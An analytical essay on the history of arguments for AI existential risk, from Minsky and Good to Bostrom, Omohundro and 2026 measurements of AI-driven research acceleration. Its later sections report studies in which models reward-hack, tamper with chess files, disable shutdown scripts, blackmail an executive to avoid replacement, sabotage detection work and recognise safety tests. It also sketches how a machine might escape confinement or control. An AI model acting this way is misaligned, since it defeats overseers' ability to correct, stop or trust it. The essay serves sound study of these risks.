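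The sentence people usually quote from Minsky, about the danger of trying to "relieve ourselves of the responsibility of understanding exactly how our wishes will be realized", is not in the printed book. The book has a plainer remark, that it is "always dangerous to leave much choice of means to any servants". The familiar wording comes from a web text headed *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names* (Minsky, 1984), with a note that it was considerably revised. It also appears in Minsky's *"Society of Mind" version of epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel, "True Names"* (1984). Both texts are dated 1 October 1984, so the wording may well be as old as people suppose.

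### From yeast to paperclips

Maxwell Cade came closer to Yudkowsky's sentence in his 1966 book *Other Worlds Than Ours*. He imagined a super-intelligent machine that decides on a major change of environment and might show the biological society that had served it "no more consideration than a brewer gives to colonies of yeast" that have done their work. The comparison suggests indifference rather than hatred. But Cade gave no reason why the machine would want to change the environment, and his comparison assumes that it no longer needs us.

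*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) listed "badly programmed superintelligence" among the ways intelligent life on Earth could come to a sudden end. The designers of a superintelligence might mistakenly give it goals that lead it to "annihilate humankind", if its intellectual advantage gives it the power to do so. In Bostrom's example, they ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. Bostrom described the mistake as raising a subgoal to the status of a supergoal, his word for a final goal.

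A year later, Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) used paperclips in two examples. The first shows that an artificial mind need not have human motives. Its sole goal could be to make as many paperclips as possible, and it would resist any attempt to alter that goal. The second illustrates a programming error. A well-meaning team makes a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the superintelligence transforms the Earth, and then more and more of space, into "paperclip manufacturing facilities". Bostrom does not say what happens to the people on Earth, though in many retellings the machine turns them into paperclips.

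Bostrom argued that even a very intelligent machine would not give up making paperclips as pointless, because an agent judges its options by the goals it has at the time. If its top goal is X, it has no reason to become an agent that wants Y when doing so would make X less likely. He meant this mostly as reassurance that a superintelligence that starts out friendly will stay friendly, just as a true friend would not choose to become someone who wants to hurt you. But the same reasoning implies that a superintelligence given the wrong goal by mistake will keep it. Bostrom applied the argument only to minds with a clearly identified top goal, which he thought humans might not have.

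### Two ways for a goal to do harm

The mathematical example contains two mechanisms that are easy to confuse. The first is how the machine gets the wrong goal. People want a theorem for some other purpose, perhaps a safer bridge, and would give it up if proving it began to kill people. Once the designers have made the theorem the machine's final goal, the machine has no such limit. The second is why pursuing that goal kills people. Calculation uses matter and energy that people also need, and the machine takes them as a means to its end.

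These two problems can occur separately. In Wiener's bottle factory, a subgoal, output, replaces the real goal of profit, but the machine takes nothing from anyone else. If an owner cares only about profit, a machine given exactly the goal he intends may still ruin his neighbours by what it takes from them. Better communication between owner and machine would save the factory owner but would not help the neighbours.

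The general argument about resources comes from Stephen Omohundro, an American computer scientist. *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which appeared in conference proceedings the following February, argued that a system with a harmless goal may still cause harm. It opened with a chess-playing robot, which Omohundro thought would be dangerous unless someone designed it very carefully. A robot whose only goal is to win at chess cannot win while it is off, so it will resist anyone who tries to turn it off, as he said in Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 talk the basic AI drives* (2009). It will also try to acquire computing power to improve its play and money to pay for chess books and tutors, according to Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), which adds that the robot would spread copies of itself so that losing any one of them would matter less.

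For a chess-playing robot, survival and money are instrumental goals, pursued only because they help with chess. A robot built to cure cancer would have much the same goals. Omohundro called them "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless the designers counteract them. He arrived at them through economics, by asking what a perfectly rational agent would do. As Sotala and Yampolskiy explain in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), he added that an agent which breaks the axioms of rational choice has weaknesses that others can exploit, so a capable system has a reason to make itself more rational.

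Yudkowsky's remark about atoms depends on Omohundro's argument that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more material. Without that argument, the remark is open to a criticism Yudkowsky himself made in the same chapter, since an AI may have no interest in something it can use. He warned against the mistake of thinking that a powerful intelligence will do something because it could, which he called the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy.

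### An example with numbers

Suppose a machine divides 100 units of electricity between a paperclip factory and a town. Each unit makes 10 paperclips. The town needs 40 units for its water, heating and hospital, and each unit it lacks does 50 points of harm, where one point cancels the value of one paperclip. If the factory gets *x* units, with *x* between 60 and 100, it makes 10*x* paperclips and the town suffers 50(*x* − 60) points of harm.

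| Power to factory | Power to town | Paperclips | Harm | Paperclips minus harm | Paperclips minus a tenth of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 600 | 0 | 600 | 600 |
| 80 | 20 | 800 | 1,000 | −200 | 700 |
| 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 2,000 | −1,000 | 800 |

A machine that counts only paperclips ranks the blackout first because its calculation leaves out the town. The ranking therefore involves no judgment about the hospital's worth. If the objective subtracts the full harm, the ranking reverses.

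The last column is more worrying because the designers have counted harm to the townspeople, though with a weight of only a tenth, and the machine still cuts off their power. Each extra unit brings 10 paperclips and 50*w* points of counted harm, where *w* is the weight, so the town keeps its power only if *w* is more than 0.2. Getting human welfare partly right can therefore have the same result as leaving it out. The example exaggerates this a little because both quantities grow linearly, so the best plan is always one extreme or the other. If each additional paperclip were worth less than the one before, the machine might stop partway.

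A machine that hated the town would add the harm to its score, giving 600, 1,800 and 3,000, and would rank the plans the same way as the indifferent machine. But if the factory's cable could carry only 60 units, the indifferent machine would gain nothing from a blackout and would leave the town alone, while the hostile one would cause a blackout anyway. People can protect themselves from an indifferent machine by making sure it gains nothing by harming them. If there is a probability *p* that the townspeople respond to a blackout by shutting down the factory before it has made anything, seizing everything yields an expected 1,000(1 − *p*) paperclips, compared with a certain 600 if the machine leaves the town alone. The machine will hold back whenever *p* is above 0.4, so the danger comes from machines that people can no longer stop.

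### What the argument needs

The full argument has these premises:

- Someone builds a superintelligence, and it has the power to get its way.
- It pursues a goal consistently, choosing plans by how well they serve that goal.
- The orthogonality thesis is true: almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.
- The goal that it ends up with omits, or counts too little, something people need.
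- For most goals of this kind, it helps to gather resources and to stay switched on.
- Nobody corrects the machine in time.

Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis in 2012, though the paperclip example already relied on it. He thought that our experience of minds misleads us because we have met so few kinds. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem to us about as different as two minds can be, but someone examining their brains under a microscope might not be able to tell them apart.

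The orthogonality thesis establishes only that a brilliant machine with a foolish goal is possible, not that one is likely, which is less than people sometimes suppose. The argument also needs the next premise, about the goals that builders will in fact produce. When Yudkowsky asked the economist Bryan Caplan which of his premises he denied, Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" and found the rest of the statement on orthogonality too full of jargon to judge. Someone can grant that much and still expect niceness to be fairly easy to train.

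Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon attacked the thesis more directly in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022). They argued that the case for danger uses "intelligence" in two senses. Its defenders claim that machines will surpass us in general intelligence, the sort humans have, which includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth pursuing. But their claim that intelligence can go with any goal is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given end. A machine with general intelligence could reconsider whether to make paperclips, while one with only instrumental intelligence would lack the human ability to question its goals, and nobody has shown that it would escape our control.

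They are right that the argument cannot assume all of human intelligence in one premise and remove part of it in another. But planning, engineering and persuasion are all means to ends, and a machine that excelled at them would be dangerous even if it never reflected on its purposes. A machine that did ask whether paperclips are worthwhile would need a standard to judge by, and Bostrom's point about goals suggests that the standard would be how many paperclips result. To escape this, one has to hold that there are moral truths which a clever enough mind will discover, and that anyone who grasps them will be moved to act on them. Philosophers call the second claim moral internalism, and they still disagree about it. In 2003 Bostrom was willing to suppose that a superintelligence would be better than we are at moral thinking, but he still thought that its designers would have to give it the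 motive to do good.

### Understanding, trade and other ways out

Perhaps the most common objection is that a superintelligence would know what we meant. An article in Scientific American argues that a robot ordered to fetch coffee would have a reason to preserve itself, and so an incentive to disable its off switch, because it can't fetch coffee once it is switched off. The objection is that any machine able to carry out such a plan would surely understand that nobody wants coffee fetched that way. In 2003, Bostrom proposed making use of this understanding by asking the superintelligence to work out the real intention behind our request.

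The proposal works only if the machine already aims to do what we intend. Otherwise it can understand the request perfectly and carry on as before. The objection does make the literal-minded genie of fairy tales a poor model, because the builders no longer have to anticipate every misreading, but they still have to produce a machine that aims to act on the right one. In *Friendly superintelligent AI*, Prinzing argues that most of the final goals we could give a machine can be fulfilled in some perverse way. In one example from the survey by Sotala and Yampolskiy, a machine told to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible might, without misunderstanding the instruction, alter people's brains so that they want only what is easy to provide.

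Economists have offered a more reassuring reply based on comparative advantage, the theory that two parties can both gain from specialising and trading even if one is better at everything. Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that we should worry less about whether future robots share our values than about whether they obey laws that let both sides do business.

Trade would protect the town in the example as long as the townspeople had something to sell. Suppose the factory needs them for repairs and makes only half as much without them. Cutting off the town's power then yields 500 paperclips, while leaving it on yields 600, so the machine does better to leave it on. Once robots can do the repairs, cutting the power yields 1,000 again. The theory shows that trading is better than having no dealings, but the machine could also take everything, which yields more paperclips whenever the townspeople's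 work is worth less than the 400 it could make with their electricity. To prevent this, Hanson's laws would have to restrain a machine strong enough to break them.

A further objection is that real systems do not single-mindedly maximise anything. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post from a research project at Utrecht University, argues that in Omohundro's picture the goal always justifies the means. As the table shows, the goal justifies the means only when nothing else in the objective has enough weight, and Omohundro thought that careful design could prevent this. The disagreement is about how systems behave when their builders have taken ordinary care, a question that experiments can now test.

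### Reward hacking in language models

Developers train a language model instead of writing down its final goal in the way Bostrom imagined. They first train it to predict human writing, then use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score from a test, a person or another program. The score is only a stand-in for what they want, so Wiener's warning about imitations applies. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets a high score without doing the intended task.

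METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, reported many cases of models cheating in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). On a set of AI research problems, OpenAI's model o3 cheated in 39 of 128 attempts, or about 30 per cent. In one attempt, o3 was supposed to write a faster routine, but it searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring program had already calculated, and returned that. On another set of mostly software tasks, where o3 usually could not see how METR would score it, it cheated in under 1 per cent of attempts.

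METR also asked o3 ten times whether such behaviour matched what the user wanted, and it answered no every time. This is the best evidence so far on the objection that a clever machine would know what we meant, because o3 cheated even though it knew, or could at least say when asked, that the user didn't want it to.

*Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Bondarenko et al., 2025), from Palisade Research, describes an experiment that resembles Omohundro's example of a chess robot. The researchers told models to beat Stockfish, a chess program far too strong for them, and gave them access to the computer that ran the game. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to tamper with the game in 37 per cent of its attempts and won that way in 6 per cent, for instance by rewriting the file that recorded the positions of the pieces. DeepSeek's R1 tried to tamper in 11 per cent. Neither model sought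 money or copied itself to other machines. They cheated at the task they were given, which supports Wiener's point about purposes more than Omohundro's point about resources.

### Self-preservation and blackmail

Evidence on instrumental goals is harder to interpret. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter and colleagues, also at Palisade, had models solve a series of easy mathematics problems. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down when the model asked for the next problem. In 79 of 100 runs, o3 disabled the shutdown script so it could finish. When instructed to allow the shutdown, it still disabled the script in 7 of 100 runs.

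In the original experiment, the models had received two conflicting orders and mostly followed the one about mathematics. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, reran it in 2025 with an instruction stating that the shutdown took priority over the problems, the sabotage disappeared. The original behavior resembles that of the robot that protects its off switch so that it can fetch the coffee. It falls short of showing a drive to survive, although badly worded orders could still lead a model to resist shutdown.

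In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave 16 models control of an invented company's email account. Each model learned from the messages that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose him in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent. In a control version with no threat of replacement and no conflict over the company's goals, the models did not blackmail him. The researchers had arranged the story so that blackmail was almost the only option left, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often it would happen in a real office. The results do show that models can find a harmful means to an end without anyone suggesting it, and sometimes use it.

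All these results concern failures in a consistent direction. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele and colleagues examined how consistent failures usually are. They gave models the same problems many times and separated the errors that recurred from those that varied between attempts. The longer the models reasoned, the larger the share of their error that varied. A paperclip maximiser, by contrast, would competently make the same mistake every time. The models they tested are now well behind the best, and longer tasks may favour systems that pursue one goal consistently, but the result is a reason to doubt that greater ability automatically brings the single-mindedness the argument assumes.

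### When the answers are hostile

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) reports the evidence that fits Yudkowsky's sentence worst. The researchers trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning it. The examples contained nothing about humanity or AI. The researchers then asked the model open questions on other subjects. On eight questions they had selected, they classed about 20 per cent of its answers as misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The model wrote that AI should enslave humans, named Nazi leaders as ideal dinner guests, and suggested that a bored user take a large dose of sleeping pills. In the version that *Nature* published in January 2026, the rate reached 50 per cent in some models.

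A second group of models trained on secure code showed no such effect. Neither did models trained on the insecure code when the user in the examples explained that he needed it for a computer security class. The code was the same, so the effect must have come from what supplying it implied about the assistant. The human writing used to train a model includes many characters who would secretly sabotage a stranger's program, and few of them are kind in other ways. Later in 2025, researchers at OpenAI found support for this explanation when they identified a pattern of internal activity that they associated with a "toxic persona". They could largely undo the damage with a few hundred examples of good behaviour.

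The practical difference does not depend on whether such a model feels hatred. In the example of the town, a machine acting out this character might cause the blackout even when the factory's cable was full. Advising a bored stranger to take an overdose gains the model nothing, so ensuring that it gains nothing from harm would not prevent such advice.

The experiment also affects how one should use the orthogonality thesis. The thesis concerns which minds are possible, so the experiment does not refute it. But defenders of the thesis often treat goals as if builders drew them at random from an enormous range, whereas training on human text produces traits in bundles, as they occur in people. Bryson and Kime thought in 1998 that machines would not acquire the human combination of traits, but the machine in this experiment acquired a good deal of it. The bundling could help as well as harm,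 since decent behaviour in one area may spread to others in the same way.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic connected this hostility to reward hacking in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks Anthropic had used for its real models. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help write a program for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of cases. A badly specified score, the mistake Wiener described, had produced behaviour closer to that of Warwick's machines. The researchers repeated the training with a line in the instructions telling the model that cheating was acceptable on these tasks. It cheated as much as before,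 but the other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent.

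## Rapid self-improvement and the lack of a second chance

The argument about indifferent machines assumes that nobody corrects the machine in time. Engineers usually learn to make a dangerous technology safer after it fails, as they did over decades of boiler explosions and aircraft crashes. The early speakers doubted that this would work for AI. A machine that improves itself could leave people very little time to correct it, and a machine cleverer than its operators might prevent them from doing so.

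### Good's explosion

Good had part of the idea by 1951. In a short book review, *Review of D. R. Hartree, Calculating Instruments and Machines*, he wrote that a machine would probably go from being a man's intellectual inferior to his superior if it "could do its own programming". The mathematician John von Neumann had come close to the same idea in a 1949 lecture, quoted in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity*. He said that automata below a critical size can build only simpler automata, but that above that size each could build others more complex than itself, and the process could become "explosive".

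In 1959 Good described the explosion. Once people had a good enough machine, perhaps costing $100 million, they could have it design a better one. He expected little warning, because he thought no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near the critical size. The period between having no very good machine and having a great many extremely good ones would then be very short. He valued attempts to simulate intelligence on ordinary computers partly because they would lengthen this period and give people a chance to adapt. He was too gloomy about the lack of warning, since language models were useful to millions of people for years before they could do much to design their successors.

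The version that later writers quote comes from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It has five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can, by definition, "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
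5. The first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The third step is sound if better designers make better products. The first machine designs better than the people who built it, so it should be able to improve on their work, and the same reasoning applies to its successor. But this doesn't establish how much better each machine will be. If the gains shrink fast enough, the series levels off well short of an explosion, so "unquestionably" is too strong. People often drop the proviso in the last step when they quote the sentence. It is a strange safeguard, because it relies on the machine to explain how to control it.

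The definition also starts from a machine already far more intelligent than any human, and Good relied on a guess to get there from the human level. The computer scientist B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable", without offering a calculation, that twice the money would buy an ultraintelligent one. He also thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century.

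Good mentioned a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He replied that the machine could improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. The objection deserves a fuller answer, because if Bostrom was right that a machine will protect its goals, a badly designed successor is as much a threat to the machine as the machine is to people. The machine would have a reason to delay building a successor until it knew how to pass its goals on intact.

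### Vinge and Yudkowsky on speed

In "The Coming Technological Singularity" (1993), Vinge estimated when the explosion would happen. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023, but the wider range has not yet passed.

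Vernor Vinge expected the change to be abrupt, by analogy with the appearance of humans. People can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can test possibilities in their heads, while natural selection tests them by letting animals live or die. He thought machines that ran such tests much faster still would differ from us as much as we differ from other animals. In his view, I. J. Good had captured the essence of runaway self-improvement but had not pursued its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would no more be our tool than we are the tools of rabbits.

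Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter explains the suddenness by analogy with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. The physicists added uranium and graphite layer by layer. The outcome depended on *k*, the average number of new fissions that each fission set off. With *k* just below 1, the reaction died away. At 1.0006, the value the reactor reached, the reaction doubled in intensity about every two minutes until the team stopped it.

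Yudkowsky argued that if each improvement to an AI leads on average to 0.9994 further improvements, the chain stops after about 1,700 improvements, but at an average of 1.0006 it can continue indefinitely. A project could therefore cross the threshold of one through steady, undramatic work, and its builders could infer little about what came next from their slow progress up to that point.

Yudkowsky also thought that an AI might suddenly acquire much more computing power, for instance by spreading over the Internet. People might perceive a jump even if progress had been steady. On a scale of intelligence that includes mice and chimpanzees, the village idiot and Einstein are almost in the same place, so a steadily improving machine would pass quickly from one to the other. This would look like a jump because we think of the two as far apart. Yudkowsky considered sharp jumps most likely, but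 he admitted that he could not calculate this from a confirmed theory, and he wanted plans that would not fail disastrously if no jump came.

### A model of the time available

Fermi's *k* counts improvements and says nothing about how long they take. For that, suppose the first machine needs a time *t* to design its successor, and each later generation takes a fixed fraction *r* of the time of the one before. The first *n* generations then take

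*t* + *tr* + *tr*² + … + *tr*ⁿ⁻¹ = *t*(1 − *r*ⁿ)/(1 − *r*)

when *r* is not 1, and *nt* when it is. If *r* is below 1, the total never exceeds *t*/(1 − *r*), however many generations there are. If *r* is 1 or more, it grows without limit. With a first generation of twelve months, the running totals are:

| Generations completed | Months elapsed, *r* = 0.5 | Months elapsed, *r* = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
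| 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 18 | 25.2 |
| 3 | 21 | 39.7 |
| 5 | 23.3 | 73.3 |
| 10 | just under 24 | 191.2 |
| Limit | 24 | none |

Now suppose that the second machine introduces a serious fault, which people need six months to discover. When *r* is 0.5, that machine is ready at month 18. People find the fault at month 24, when the whole series is complete and every later machine may have inherited it. When *r* is 1.1, the second machine is ready soon after month 25. People find the fault at month 31, more than eight months before the third machine is due.

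The model is unrealistic because nobody can fit infinitely many generations into two years. Training runs, experiments and chip factories all take some minimum time. If each generation takes at least a month, only finitely many fit into two years, but with *r* at 0.5 a new machine still arrives every month from the fifth generation on, too fast for a six-month inspection to keep up.

It also gives the number of generations but not how capable each one is. If the first generation adds 10 per cent to the machine's ability, the next 5 per cent, the next 2.5 per cent and so on, the final machine is only a little over 20 per cent better than the original, even if the whole process takes a weekend. An explosion in Good's sense needs both short generations and gains that do not shrink.

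### Switching the machine off

The obvious remedy is to cut the power, which takes minutes rather than months. Good argued in *Some Future Social Repercussions of Computers* (1970) that the machine could prevent this by choosing its own operators and later replacing them. It could prefer older men, who would not worry about losing their jobs, and have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Until the last stages, the scheme needs no force, because each step is advice that a sensible employer might accept. Good concluded that people must keep an eye on the machine's motivation, as they should with politicians.

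Warwick argued that people would be unable to switch the machines off, even without any scheming by the machines, because people had come to rely on them. He gave the example of the Internet, which he called too big to turn off. That overstates the difficulty, since Egypt's government cut off nearly all of its country's Internet for about five days in 2011. But that shutdown was brief and limited to one country, and it did enough damage that no government would do it lightly. People who depend on a machine can still switch it off, but because doing so would harm them, they may put off the decision while they argue about whether the danger is real.

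Vinge considered the proposal to confine the machine and limit its access to the outside. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. He argued that, over years of their own time, the prisoners could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. At that ratio, a year for a prisoner lasts about 32 seconds for the masters.

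A confined machine that knows little about what confines it may learn nothing more, however long it thinks. Its operators could also refuse to act on any advice they did not understand, but then they could hardly use their very expensive machine. Confinement is difficult mainly because people build such machines for their advice, and a less careful rival gets more out of his machine.

Good and Vinge assume that the machine has the goal of staying on or escaping, and Omohundro's argument about instrumental goals gives a reason for this assumption. Warwick's point holds even if the machine has no goals.

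### Bostrom on trial and error

In his 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom wrote that people's attitudes to danger come from long experience with things like wild animals, car accidents, epidemics and Chernobyl. These killed some people and left others to learn from what had happened. He argued that trial and error cannot work for existential risks, because nobody is in a position to learn from the error. People would have to foresee such a disaster and act beforehand.

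Bostrom's claim that humanity cannot learn by trial and error is true almost by definition for the final disaster, but smaller ones may or may not come first. Companies that discover their models cheating on tests are learning by trial and error, and the knowledge is useful. His claim therefore matters most in two situations. In the first, machines improve so fast that no small failures come before the large one. In the second, people draw the wrong lesson from small failures, because a machine that is too weak to resist correction behaves differently from one that can resist it.

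### Hanson's reply

Hanson argued against the sudden jump in a long debate with Yudkowsky in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared. He expected growth to speed up. He estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under foraging, every thousand years under farming, and every fifteen years under industry. Another transition of the same kind could bring the doubling time down to weeks. But he doubted that one project could do this by itself while everyone else made no progress.

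Hanson argued that useful intelligence consists mostly of many separate pieces of knowledge and technique, which no single team is likely to discover alone. Teams buy, copy and steal one another's innovations, so leaders rarely get very far ahead. He imagined a company that asks investors for money to build tools that improve its own toolmaking, until it takes over most of the world economy, a plan few people would believe. The computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had tried something similar in the 1960s, using computers to make his laboratory better at improving computers. He produced important inventions, including the mouse, but other people turned them into an industry.

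Yudkowsky answered that in all these cases the human brain stayed the same. Engelbart's tools helped his staff without changing their brains, whereas an AI that redesigns itself changes the mind doing the designing. Because of this difference, economic history cannot settle the question, but the difference is not evidence that the gains from such redesign are large.

If Hanson was right, a faulty machine would face many others of about the same ability, so one project's mistake would be less likely to end humanity. But the economy he described would double every few weeks, and institutions that take years to pass a law could not keep up with it, even if no machine ever seized power.

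### Diminishing returns

A panel of AI researchers convened in 2009 by their professional association, the AAAI, was also sceptical of an intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Thorstad has since made a careful case for doubt in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, which he first circulated in 2022. He argues that the hypothesis requires intelligence to grow at an accelerating rate for a long period, and that its defenders have given weak reasons to expect this. He also argues that ideas usually become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, that a process with many parts moves at the pace of its slowest part, and that large increases in computing power have often brought only modest increases in ability.

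Thorstad's main example is computer chips, which kept improving only because companies hired more and more researchers. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues calculated that doubling the density of transistors on a chip now takes more than eighteen times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

The example can also support the other side. Density doubled about twenty times over the period, so each doubling took roughly 15 per cent more effort than the last. If AI research followed the same pattern, and each doubling of a machine's ability increased the available research effort by more than 15 per cent, each doubling would take less time than the one before, and *r* would be below 1. Machines that do research might well provide that much. Thorstad's point about computing power is harder to answer, since a chip with twice as many transistors does not make a machine twice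 as intelligent. Diminishing returns prevent improvement from accelerating only if they grow faster than research effort does, and before 2026 hardly anyone outside the companies could measure either.

### The pace in late 2026

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published one such measurement in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model that has finished pretraining, the first stage of training, predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it has not seen. On OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Assuming natural logarithms, 0.99 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. At about 0.76, which corresponds to 2.1 tokens, a model began to solve open mathematics problems that OpenAI had been giving its models for more than a year.

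Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70. A model at 0.76 would reach the middle of that range in about five months at the new rate, compared with more than three years at the old one.

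Most of this steep fall probably has a cause other than the explosion Good described, though it looks like one. OpenAI attributes the fall mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and a smaller part to automation, though it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong contributor gw (2026) explains that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and gained the benefit of two years of human research at once. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the score had hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which fits this account. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artifact of the measurement.

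Pretraining loss also misses much of the progress in AI, which continued even in years when the loss stayed flat. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities, with much of the difference coming from reinforcement learning.

Better evidence about the self-improvement loop comes from Anthropic, which let METR examine its internal data for eleven weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimates that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's own index put the rate at 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident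 that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI.

The size of the effect is uncertain. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Still, the results now show machines helping to build better machines, which no results showed in 1965 or 2008.

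If the pace doubles, progress that once took twelve months takes about six. This matches the first step of the model when *r* is 0.5, but a single large gain from a new tool would look the same, and only further halvings would distinguish the two. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR had changed its mind about this several times and was not confident. Thorstad's objection is therefore weaker than it was, but not refuted.

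In informal polls, Anthropic's staff thought that the newest model made them about twelve times as productive. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, but even if they were right, the company as a whole could easily be only twice as fast. If AI speeds up tasks that used to fill 55 per cent of working time by a factor of twelve, and the other tasks take as long as before, the whole job takes half as long. Even if AI did those tasks instantly, the speed-up would be only about 2.2, so going further would require AI to take over the other tasks.

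AI's ability to do research is improving unevenly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents raised their success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October 2026. They succeeded in 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35 per cent of those that involved launching them. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that AI's ability to do real research is growing much more slowly than influential forecasts predicted.

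The evidence so far favours Hanson on whether progress would be shared. In November, Microsoft measured one of its own models on OpenAI's test and got 0.819, which it said was close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. No company has left the rest behind. Yudkowsky can fairly cite mathematics, where a modest fall in the score brought a sudden leap in what the model could do. He said of OpenAI's graph that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

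### Noticing a fault in time

Trial and error still works on the systems of 2026. After a July incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, OpenAI's safety and alignment research began growing significantly faster. Whether or not the mistake was its own, the company was still able to respond. This is evidence that people get second chances with present systems, which they can still shut down, but it doesn't show whether they will get one with a machine that can prevent them from shutting it down.

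In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. If so, the warning came late by the company's own standard, even though development was far slower than Good imagined.

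Tests may also be getting less informative. In a research note published by METR in November 2026, Girit, Hariharan and Shor compared 19 tests of alignment with 36 tests of ability. They found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looks fake or the task looks like a trap. A model that recognises a safety test can behave well until the test ends. In the model above, the six months people need to find a fault could then become much longer. Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising tests as their log-perplexity falls. He wrote that a burst of advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027, and that progress on alignment and monitoring is unlikely to be fast enough to let it proceed at full speed.

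## What counts as an existential risk

Butler, Good and Warwick each described what machines might do to people, but they had no general name for a disaster of that size and no way to compare it with others. Bostrom provided both in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, which listed a badly programmed superintelligence alongside nuclear war, engineered viruses and asteroids, and defined what these dangers have in common.

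He measured a risk by its scope (how many people it affects), its intensity (how badly it affects each of them) and its probability. Scope and intensity give a grid of six boxes, which he filled with examples:

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

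An outcome is terminal if it kills its victims or permanently prevents them from living the sort of life they aspire to. For one person, a life sentence in prison would be terminal in this sense. An existential risk is one where an adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

The word "permanently" excludes disasters from which humanity could recover. A Nazi-style regime that ruled the world for ten years would not qualify as an existential risk, and neither would a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, though it could destroy the cities it hit.

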